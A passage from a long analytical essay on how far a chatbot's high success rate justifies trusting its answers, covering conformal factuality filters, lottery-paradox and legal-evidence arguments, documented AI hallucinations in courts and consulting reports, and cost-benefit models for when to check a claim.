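The chance that a flagged answer is false also depends on the reference class. On the obscure subjects in the earlier example, where 40% of the answers are wrong, a flagged answer has an 84% chance of being false and an unflagged one has a 13% chance. On well-known subjects, where 1% of answers are wrong, a flagged answer has a 7.5% chance of being false. A user who sees only the flag can't tell which figure applies.

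Some detectors come with a guarantee about false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) describes one that combines several scores, such as semantic entropy, and compares each with its values on prompts that the model answers correctly. If 4 of 99 such prompts have a score at least as suspicious as a new prompt's, the new prompt's p-value for that score is (1 + 4) ÷ (1 + 99), or 0.05. The detector flags the prompt if its p-values are low enough. With enough correctly answered prompts, this very probably keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen limit, such as 10%.

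That limit applies to the share of correct answers that the detector flags, not to the share of flags that are mistaken. The checker in the table has a false alarm rate of exactly 10%, yet 70% of its flags are mistaken with one model and more than 92% with the other. Li and colleagues also chose their correctly answered prompts using ROUGE-L, the word-matching measure that can mark a right answer wrong.

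### Calibration within groups

A chatbot that attached "95% sure" to all 1,000 answers in the earlier example would be almost perfectly calibrated overall, but far too confident about obscure subjects and slightly too cautious about the rest. Calibration within groups requires the stated confidence to match the success rate in every group on a list. The chatbot could meet that standard by saying "99%" for well-known subjects and "60%" for obscure ones. In a version called multicalibration, the groups can overlap, so one answer might count towards the groups for music, dates and long answers.

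Roth and Tolbert argue that having many predictions to make reduces the reference class problem. Suppose two checkers have passed the same tests, but one gives a certain 1,000 claims a 95% chance of being true and the other gives them 60%. Those 1,000 claims are themselves a reference class. If people label a sample and find that 80% are true, both checkers are wrong about the class, and their developers can correct them. Two checkers therefore can't give very different probabilities for a large share of claims and remain equally well supported by the data.

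They can still disagree about one claim. No sample of labels can show whether that claim's "real" probability was 95% or 60%, and Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics alone can't solve the problem of individual probabilities.

### Conformal factuality

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from labelled examples so that the long-run error rate stays under a chosen limit. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use it to remove doubtful claims from a model's answers:

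1. A language model splits each of n answers into claims, and people label every claim.
2. A scoring method rates how likely each claim is to be true. One method has GPT-4 write five more answers and counts how many of them contain the claim.
3. A program finds each answer's safe threshold, the lowest one that removes all its false claims. If a true claim scores 5, a false one 3 and another true one 2, the threshold has to be just above 3. The true claim that scored 2 is lost as well.
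4. The program sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the error rate the developer will accept.
5. For each new answer, the program removes the claims that score below this threshold, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

With 99 labelled answers and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the chosen threshold, so the filter removes every false claim. The filtered answer therefore has a 90% chance of containing no errors.

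With n labelled answers and a target of 1 − α, the chance is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), provided no two safe thresholds are equal. A stricter target needs more labelled answers, with at least 99 for a 99% guarantee and at least 999 for 99.9%.

The proof holds however poor the scores are, but with random scores, for example, the filter would have to remove far more true claims. Using the counting method, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4's biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter removed roughly half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share of answers without a false claim rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims.

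"Correct" here means whatever the labellers accepted. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers, so they labelled 50 answers for each set of questions themselves. They counted subjective claims as correct.

The 90% is also an average over many questions. If nine tenths of the questions are about well-known subjects, a filter could meet the target when 95% of the answers on those subjects are free of errors but only 45% of the answers on obscure subjects are. Someone reading about the obscure chemist would then have a less than even chance of getting an error-free text, even though the system's 90% guarantee is valid.

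The average is also taken over possible sets of labelled examples. A developer who happens to draw easy ones gets a threshold that is too low. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each test used only 25 answers. With 99 labelled answers and a 90% target, the long-run success rate would typically vary by about 3 points.

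### Guarantees for particular topics

An ideal filter would be right 90% of the time for every kind of question, however narrowly defined. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, cite earlier proofs that no method can guarantee this without strong assumptions about the data, unless its output is too vague or empty to be useful. Their method instead guarantees the rate for each group of questions on a list chosen in advance.

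They tested this on short biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo, grouped by how often people had viewed the person's Wikipedia page. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed its target by different amounts in different groups, while the new filter stayed close to it in all of them by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. The task was fairly lenient, since a biography could pass with up to three false claims.

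Cherian and colleagues also let the guarantee vary with the question. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee left almost all of it. Their program chooses a level that should keep at least 70% of the claims, then reports that level to the user. On medical questions, the levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. A user who sees "63%" at least knows that the answer needs checking, which they couldn't learn from a fixed overall rate.

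Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, set a separate threshold for each group and use a weighted average of three language models' scores. Their filter, MACI, starts with the most probable claim and adds others while the product of the estimated probabilities stays high enough. For example, three claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 have a product of 0.91, and adding a fourth with a probability of 0.9 lowers it to 0.82.

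The table shows results on medical answers, which Noh and colleagues grouped by their risk of containing false claims.

| Filter | Error-free answers, low risk (80% target) | Error-free answers, high risk (80% target) | Claims kept (90% target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 84% | 73% | 2% |
| Cherian and colleagues, fixed level | 83% | 78% | 31% |
| MACI | 79% | 80% | 50% |

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter met its 80% target overall but fell short of it for the patients with the riskiest questions. MACI fixed this shortfall for the groups on its list. Each group still contains easier and harder questions, so the reference class problem remains on a smaller scale.

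### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones, but users ask about new subjects and developers change their models. Noh and colleagues set MACI's thresholds on easier questions and tested it on harder ones. With an 80% target, only 65% to 77% of answers were free of errors, depending on the risk group. Giving more weight to the labelled questions that resembled the test questions raised this to between 75% and 84%, although the high-risk group did slightly worse than before.

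Changing the model can also break the guarantee. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems.

In another test, they replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the labelled examples brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. A developer would also have to know in advance how common such errors would be.

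Even a change of settings can alter a success rate. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) used a version of conformal prediction for multiple-choice questions. It keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff, and the resulting set should include the correct option 90% of the time. They kept the questions and the trained models the same and changed only the temperature and the precision of the models' stored numbers.

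Lowering the temperature makes a model's probabilities more extreme. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15 and, at temperature 1, a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 and option B 0.2. Both options stay in the set. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, so the program drops B, even if B is correct.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models on one difficult exam, at a temperature of 0.5 and low numerical precision. When they set the cutoff under the same conditions, the sets included the correct option 90.2% of the time. With cutoffs from 11 other combinations of settings, the average was 63.9% and the lowest was 50.8%. On other tests the effect was smaller or reversed. A developer can protect against such drops by computing a cutoff for every combination and using the most cautious cutoff, but the sets then contain more wrong options.

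### How much text survives

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims, so a system can reach its target largely by deleting whole answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measures this in systems that search for documents up to three times before answering. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on two sets of questions. "Fully supported" means that GPT-4o mini itself judged every remaining claim to be supported by the documents and reference answer.

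| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Answers with any text left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 44.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

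On Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, the filter met the 95% target, with 96.4% of all answers counted as fully supported. But about nine in ten answers were empty, and only 72% of the rest were fully supported. Raising the target from 80% to 95% had left more answers empty but barely increased that share. On TriviaQA, however, the non-empty answers did become more reliable as the target rose.

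The difference probably comes from the scores. Rehman and Yeh's method scores a claim by how closely it resembles a retrieved document that also resembles the question. A false claim can use much the same words as the document, in which case any threshold high enough to remove it will also remove true claims.

These figures come from only 60 questions in each set, which Rehman and Yeh repeatedly split into 30 for setting the threshold and 30 for testing. With 30 labelled answers, a 95% target requires using the highest of their 30 safe thresholds, so one error with a high confidence score can raise the threshold enough to remove all the text from most other answers. At that target on Natural Questions, only about three of the 30 answers in each test had any text left. More labels would give steadier results, but the guarantee still wouldn't apply specifically to answers with some text left,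 because they are a different reference class with its own rate.

### A bet or an assertion

Even if the reference class is settled and 99% of statements like this one are true, it is debatable whether that justifies asserting the statement or only betting on it.

In 1961, the philosopher Henry Kyburg raised a problem for the simplest answer, which is to accept any statement that is likely enough to be true. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If a 99% chance is enough to accept a statement, a person should accept that ticket 1 will lose, ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these statements imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows is false. Similarly, a reader who accepts each of a chatbot's 1,000 claims because 99% are true seems committed to believing that all of them are true, despite expecting about ten to be false.

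One response is to accept each claim separately without accepting all of them together. Another is to deny that a high probability is enough for acceptance. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) supports a related point about knowledge by comparing two lottery tickets. One has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and its owner hasn't seen the result. The other had better odds, but its owner has read the winning numbers in a newspaper and they don't match. Allowing for misprints, the chance that this ticket won is also one in a million. Most people would say that only the newspaper reader knows their ticket lost, although the other owner could sensibly bet at high odds that theirs lost too.

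Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by asking what each owner would have believed if the ticket had won. The newspaper would probably have printed the ticket's number, so the owner who read it would have found out. The other owner would still have believed that the ticket had lost. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false.

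This idea is related to a checker's sensitivity. Accepting everything from a 99% accurate model is like using a checker with zero sensitivity, and 1% of the accepted claims are false. If a 95% accurate model is combined with the checker from the earlier table, about 1.2% of the claims that pass are false, which is almost the same. But the checker catches four fifths of the weaker model's false claims, while a reader who accepts everything from the better model catches none. The checked claim is therefore more like the ticket in the newspaper, unless it contains a kind of error that the checker always misses.

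Courts face a similar question. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes a case in which a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road and injures her. She didn't see its colour, but most of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab. Many people think this isn't enough to hold Red Cab liable, even though its taxi was probably responsible. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson's explanation is that if a verdict based only on the company's share of taxis is right, it is right by luck, while evidence about the particular taxi gives a kind of guarantee against this. Courts have not always required such evidence. In 1980, a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

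On this view, a 99% success rate justifies betting on a chatbot's claim but not asserting it. Someone who states the claim as fact implies that they have a reason to believe that particular claim, but they would have said the same if it were one of the false ones. They can still truthfully say that the chatbot answers 99% of such questions correctly, or that the claim is probably true.

The opposite answer is that pieces of evidence that are equally likely to be right deserve equal trust. An eyewitness who identifies buses correctly 70% of the time is wrong about 30 times in 100, and so is someone who always names the company that owns 70% of the buses. People also assert things from memory, which is often less than 99% reliable. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that epistemic reasons unrelated to accuracy don't straightforwardly show that statistics are insufficient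 to establish legal responsibility.

Enoch and colleagues partly agree. They think sensitivity helps explain what people count as knowledge, but that courts shouldn't care about it for its own sake. They distrust statistical evidence in court because of its effect on incentives. If a court decides by market share, for example, a driver's care on a particular night makes no difference to the verdict. Michael Pardo has argued that the law should look for safety, which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply that they also doubt safety's value to the law, and remain sceptical that theories of knowledge should shape legal policy.

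The second answer is persuasive if the 99% is the probability for the statement in question. That probability is easy to know in a fair lottery, where every ticket has the same chance, but some of a chatbot's claims are more likely to be correct than others. The model in the first table is right 95% of the time overall, so $95 is a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if it correctly answers a question drawn at random from those used to measure that rate. If someone else picks only questions on obscure subjects, the bet pays out 60% of the time and loses an average of $35. An overall success rate may therefore not be enough even for a bet, unless the questions are a fair sample of those used to measure it.

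## Whether a high success rate makes the remaining errors acceptable

Every source of information makes errors, including encyclopedias, doctors and lawyers, and people use them anyway. A defender of language models can argue in the same way:

1. The model's errors are rare.
2. They are no worse than those of the people or sources it replaces.
3. Someone catches them, or they cost little when nobody does.
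4. The model is therefore acceptable.

Evidence can support these premises for one use of a model and refute them for another. The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that the benefits outweigh the losses and that it is fair to impose the losses on the people who suffer them.

### How rare the errors are

The New York Times asked the startup Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Oumi ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. The Star gives the figures in the first two rows of this table, and the third row follows from them.

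| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers that were both correct and fully supported | about 54% | about 40% |

The answers became more accurate but harder to check. A link sometimes exposes an error. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an answer that named the Neuse River as the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, although Google had found a tourism website with the correct name, the Little River. But a lack of full support is only a weak sign of error. Even if none of the wrong answers in February had full support, only about 15% of the unsupported answers would be wrong. In that case, a reader who ignored every unsupported answer would lose correct answers amounting to 51% of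 the total to avoid the 9% that were wrong.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If 9% of them produced a wrong answer, there would be about 51 million wrong answers an hour, which fits Oumi's estimate of tens of millions. This calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. A large total doesn't show that the error rate is too high, because any source consulted so often would give millions of wrong answers. On the same assumptions, Google gave ten times as many correct answers.

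Google spokesperson Ned Adriance objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds that SimpleQA's designers kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, which makes errors more common than on ordinary questions. The 91% may therefore underestimate how often AI Overviews answer simple factual searches correctly. It is weak evidence of how accurate longer answers are on subjects such as tax or medicine.

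Oumi also used its own AI model, HallOumi, to verify the answers, because checking thousands by hand would have taken too long. If HallOumi caught every wrong answer but rejected 5% of the correct ones, the true error rate in February would be about 4%. If it rejected no correct answers but missed 30% of the wrong ones, the true rate would be about 13%.

Errors are common in some fields, such as finance. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test by Saturn, which supplies AI to financial advisers. Saturn asked chatbots 121 questions about money, five times each. On average, 17 current models passed 43% of the time, and 12% on hard questions. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time.

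Saturn's standard was strict, since an answer failed if it left out any required figure, rule, warning or deadline. More than half of the failures were incomplete answers, while 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, involved invented rules. The error rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as an error, although leaving out a deadline can harm someone as much as giving a false one.

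Specialised products can have high error rates too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Even when few claims are wrong, many long answers can contain an error. If an answer contains 50 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so 39.5% of such answers contain at least one error. To bring that share to 5%, each claim would need a 99.9% chance of being true. The share is smaller if errors cluster. For example, if 99% of claims were still true but every faulty answer contained five errors, only 10% of answers would be faulty.

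### How the errors compare with those of people

Researchers have to test both a model and the people or sources it replaces to find out whether the model's errors are worse. Oumi's study didn't make this comparison, so, as The Decoder points out, it doesn't show whether people would have found better answers by reading ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reviews several studies that did include people working without AI. In one, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but GPT-4 handled badly.

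| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it were 25% faster and received quality scores at least 30% higher. These results show that the same tool can improve work on one task and make it worse on another that looks similar, which an average over both would hide. Current models are much more capable, so the results don't indicate how often a consultant using AI would be wrong today.

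The medical study in Lijo's review, by Goh and colleagues (2025), had a better result for AI. Physicians who used it took about two minutes longer per case, but their reasoning scores were 6.5% higher. This supports giving physicians an AI assistant, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could replace them, because physicians made the decisions in both groups. The study also scored reasoning rather than counting errors, so it can't show whether a chatbot gives a wrong dose more often than a physician does.

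Human experts sometimes make many mistakes too, as the specialists who checked research reports for *DeepFact* did. On that task, a model could make many mistakes and still be no worse than an expert working alone.

Two sources with the same error rate can still make different kinds of error. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people near railway tracks. The average rating was 95.0 for perfect detection, 66.2 when the AI missed people whom a human might also have missed, and 53.0 when it missed people whom a human would be unlikely to miss. Rating the second kind of miss lower can be reasonable, because people look for the mistakes they expect and may overlook others. A senior lawyer reviewing a junior colleague's work may check whether a judgment was misread but not whether it exists.

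A model's errors can also affect many people in the same way. If each of 1,000 pharmacists misremembers 1% of doses, they will mostly misremember different ones, and a colleague may notice. A model that has learned one wrong dose can give it to everyone who asks about that drug. But a developer who finds the error may be able to correct it for all users at once, whereas each pharmacist has to be corrected separately.

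Surveys give only indirect evidence on whether people demand lower error rates from AI than from humans. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) found that people want AI tools to be more accurate at work than in private life, but it did not measure the accuracy they expect from human colleagues.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) had people choose between hiring systems with different error rates. At an error rate of 10%, they were 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system with human involvement than one that used AI alone. The difference was 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. If people wanted a human only to correct mistakes, their preference should have grown as mistakes became more common. Some applicants may therefore object to an automated decision even if it is as accurate as a human one, although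 the experiment didn't test error rates below 10%.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide the best-documented evidence on whether people catch a model's errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a nonexistent case. It had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

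New cases have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

The database can't show what share of errors people catch, because it includes only errors that someone noticed. Vaquill, a legal data company, points out that nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI went unchallenged. It also counted the penalties in the database on 12 October 2026. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases and ordered a payment in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These amounts include some legal fees as well as fines.

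A lawyer may be able to afford a $3,000 fine, but that figure does not include the harm to other people. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Charlotin lists a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled in April 2026 because the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent authorities. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin names both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI.

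Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments that found at least 25 cases with AI problems in 2026. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. A crown prosecutor also cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The imaginary case apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

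Invented cases are cheap to detect. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in a database and flags those it can't find. Other errors need more work:

- If a real case doesn't support the point, someone has to read it carefully.
- If a court has overturned the case, a specialised database can show this, but most such databases require a paid subscription.
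- If the brief gives up an argument that would have helped the client, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

As models stop inventing cases and more lawyers use lookup tools, these more expensive kinds of error will make up a larger share of those that remain. The fall in Charlotin's numbers is good evidence that fewer invented cases are reaching courts, but weaker evidence that legal errors are falling overall.

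### Errors in professional reports

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations disputed its claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The false claims had been public for about eight months.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines the report's 45 citations. Only 5 pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 had altered titles or other false details but probably referred to something real, and 12 were too vague to identify. GPTZero compared the 33 sources it could identify with the claims they accompanied, and judged that 12 supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. One source for a claim about AI agents was a railway company's 2019 press release that doesn't mention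 AI, and in another the agents were human employees.

GPTZero inferred from the pattern of errors that an AI tool had produced the citations. It sells software that detects such errors, so it has an interest in finding them. However, The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that the Financial Times verified that the claims were false and that all the organisations named disputed them.

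PwC Middle East was affected as well as KPMG. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) describes four reports with fabricated citations. Academic review can miss them too. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted papers with invented references. In these cases, readers had reason to assume that someone had already checked the work, because it carried a professional's name or had gone through review. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns that people and AI systems then repeat the false claims, so a later checker may find several pages that support them.

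### Why people check less as models improve

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did. Some had stopped because the answers were usually right. Others, 11%, checked when something looked suspicious, which doesn't help with errors that look plausible.

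Checking less can be sensible. Lijo models a reviewer who looks for one possible error in a draft. The draft contains an error with probability q. If it does, the chance that the reviewer hasn't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking saves exactly one minute on average:

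q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) ÷ κ = 1

The product q × e^(−V/κ) is the chance that an error is still in the draft when the reviewer stops. By the equation, this chance equals κ ÷ (c − R), whatever the value of q. If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, the chance is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors left after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
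| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, reducing the drafts' error rate from 10% to 1% saves more than 11 minutes per draft but leaves just as many errors in the finished work. The final error rate falls only when the drafts become good enough to use unchecked. Using a different formula from Lijo's for how quickly reviewers find errors changes the exact result somewhat.

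A reviewer who overestimates the model will check too little. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer of short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. According to the instructions, looking up a figure took 3 minutes and missing an error wasted 10 hours. Looking up all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

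When Lijo truthfully told the reviewer that 2% of drafts had an error, the reviewer looked up no figures in about three quarters of them. When truthfully told that the rate was 10% or higher, it looked up every figure. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts had an error but 30% did, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Under the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average loss of 135 minutes. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped.

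The reviewer was an AI following explicit instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure human behaviour. But a person who applies a model's overall success rate to unusually hard questions would have the same false belief and the same reason to check too little.

People who check an AI's work can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants who missed defects were often highly confident, because their checks were too general or they misread the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

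Rare errors are particularly easy to miss, so a high success rate weakens the assumption that someone will catch the errors that remain. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as an AI becomes more accurate. A reviewer might catch 90% of errors when one answer in ten is wrong, but only 50% when one in a hundred is. Making errors ten times rarer would then only halve the share of answers with an undetected error, from 1% to 0.5%.

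Automatic warnings can help people decide what to check, but too many false alarms make people ignore the warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. *AI Mismatches* (2025) partly attributes the failure of a hospital system for predicting sepsis to alert fatigue. Chatbot checkers could have the same problem, because when errors are rare, most of the checkers' flags can be mistaken.

The amount of checking needed also depends on more than accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

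### When to rely on a claim and when to check it

Suppose that acting on a claim gains b if the claim is true and loses c if it is false, compared with doing nothing. If p is the chance that it is true, the average result is pb − (1 − p)c. This is positive only if

p > c ÷ (b + c)

A perfect check costs v. For someone who would otherwise act without checking, it is worthwhile if (1 − p)c is greater than v, because it prevents the loss c whenever the claim is false. For someone who would otherwise do nothing, it is worthwhile if pb is greater than v, because it lets them act and gain b whenever the claim is true.

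The table applies these rules to three claims that each have a 99% chance of being true. The amounts are invented, except for $3,000 of the loss for the legal citation, which is the median payment in Vaquill's count.

| | Baking time in a recipe | Legal citation | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if true (b) | $5 | $200 | $50 |
| Loss if false (c) | $10 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of truth needed to act unchecked | 66.7% | 98.0% | 99.995% |
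| Average loss from errors if unchecked | $0.10 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Cost of a check (v) | $1 | $75 | $5 |
| Best choice | Use it | Check, then use it | Check, then use it |

Checking a chatbot's claim about something such as how long to bake a cake would take a cook time worth $1 and prevent an average loss of 10 cents, so it isn't worthwhile. An error in the same chatbot's cooking time for chicken could make someone ill, and the loss would be much larger.

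A 99% chance that the legal citation is correct is just enough to justify using it unchecked, but reading the case first is better. Reading it takes 15 minutes of a lawyer's time, which costs $75 at $300 an hour and prevents an average loss of $100. Only checking that the case exists costs less but misses some errors. If it catches half of them, it is worth paying up to $50 for. A brief with 20 such citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one that is false.

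Giving the drug dose unchecked would lose almost $10,000 on average, so a nurse should do this only if the chance of an error is below about 1 in 20,000. Lijo notes that the number of error-free tests needed to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below some limit is about 3 divided by that limit. Here that means about 60,000 correct answers in a row, so looking up the dose in a reliable drug reference is much easier.

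Lijo uses a related calculation to judge the consultants' results. Those who received GPT-4 and the overview of prompting saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives about 47 minutes, so using GPT-4 on that task was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than that to correct.

An overall success rate can mislead here too. If the lawyer's citation concerns an obscure point on which the model is right only 60% of the time, the lawyer would lose $3,880 on average by using the citation unchecked.

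### The case for tolerating errors

In many situations, doing nothing is not an option. A patient may need the drug whether or not a chatbot is available, and someone will have to decide on a dose. If the other source is right with probability p₀, switching to the model changes the average result by

(p − p₀)(b + c)

Using the model is better than using the other source whenever the model is more likely to be right, however large the loss from an error. Suppose a nurse working from memory would be right 98% of the time and the model is right 99% of the time. With the amounts in the table, the model is better by about $10,000 per dose, although it is far too unreliable to pass the test for acting unchecked. Rejecting the model because it sometimes gives a dangerous answer would leave patients relying on a nurse who makes such errors twice as often.

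The strongest argument for accepting a model's errors applies to people who can't get expert help. Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, observes that most people in the United States can't afford a lawyer, so those who represent themselves naturally turn to cheap AI tools. For them, the alternative may be to write a court filing without any help. Pfefferkorn also calls it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them.

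Many everyday errors are also harmless or easy to notice. Some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey didn't check AI answers because they used AI only for entertainment. A programmer can run suggested code, and a traveller can see that a recommended café has closed. Checking every such answer would waste more time than the occasional error does.

Even professional work doesn't always need a review. In Lijo's experiments, Claude Haiku 5.5 produced 140 financial briefs without any errors of its own. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the review corrected nothing. Lijo calculates that 140 clean briefs were enough to justify skipping the review at the stated costs, but Lijo had to check all of them to know they were clean.

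The argument from worse alternatives depends on choosing the right alternative. If the nurse can look up the dose in a drug reference, it isn't enough for the model to be more accurate than the nurse's memory. The comparison also leaves out using the model together with the alternative, such as having the model draft an answer and a person confirm the parts that matter most. For legal advice, finance and medicine, the studies described here don't establish how often the realistic alternatives are wrong, so the argument often rests on an untested estimate.

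### Who bears the loss

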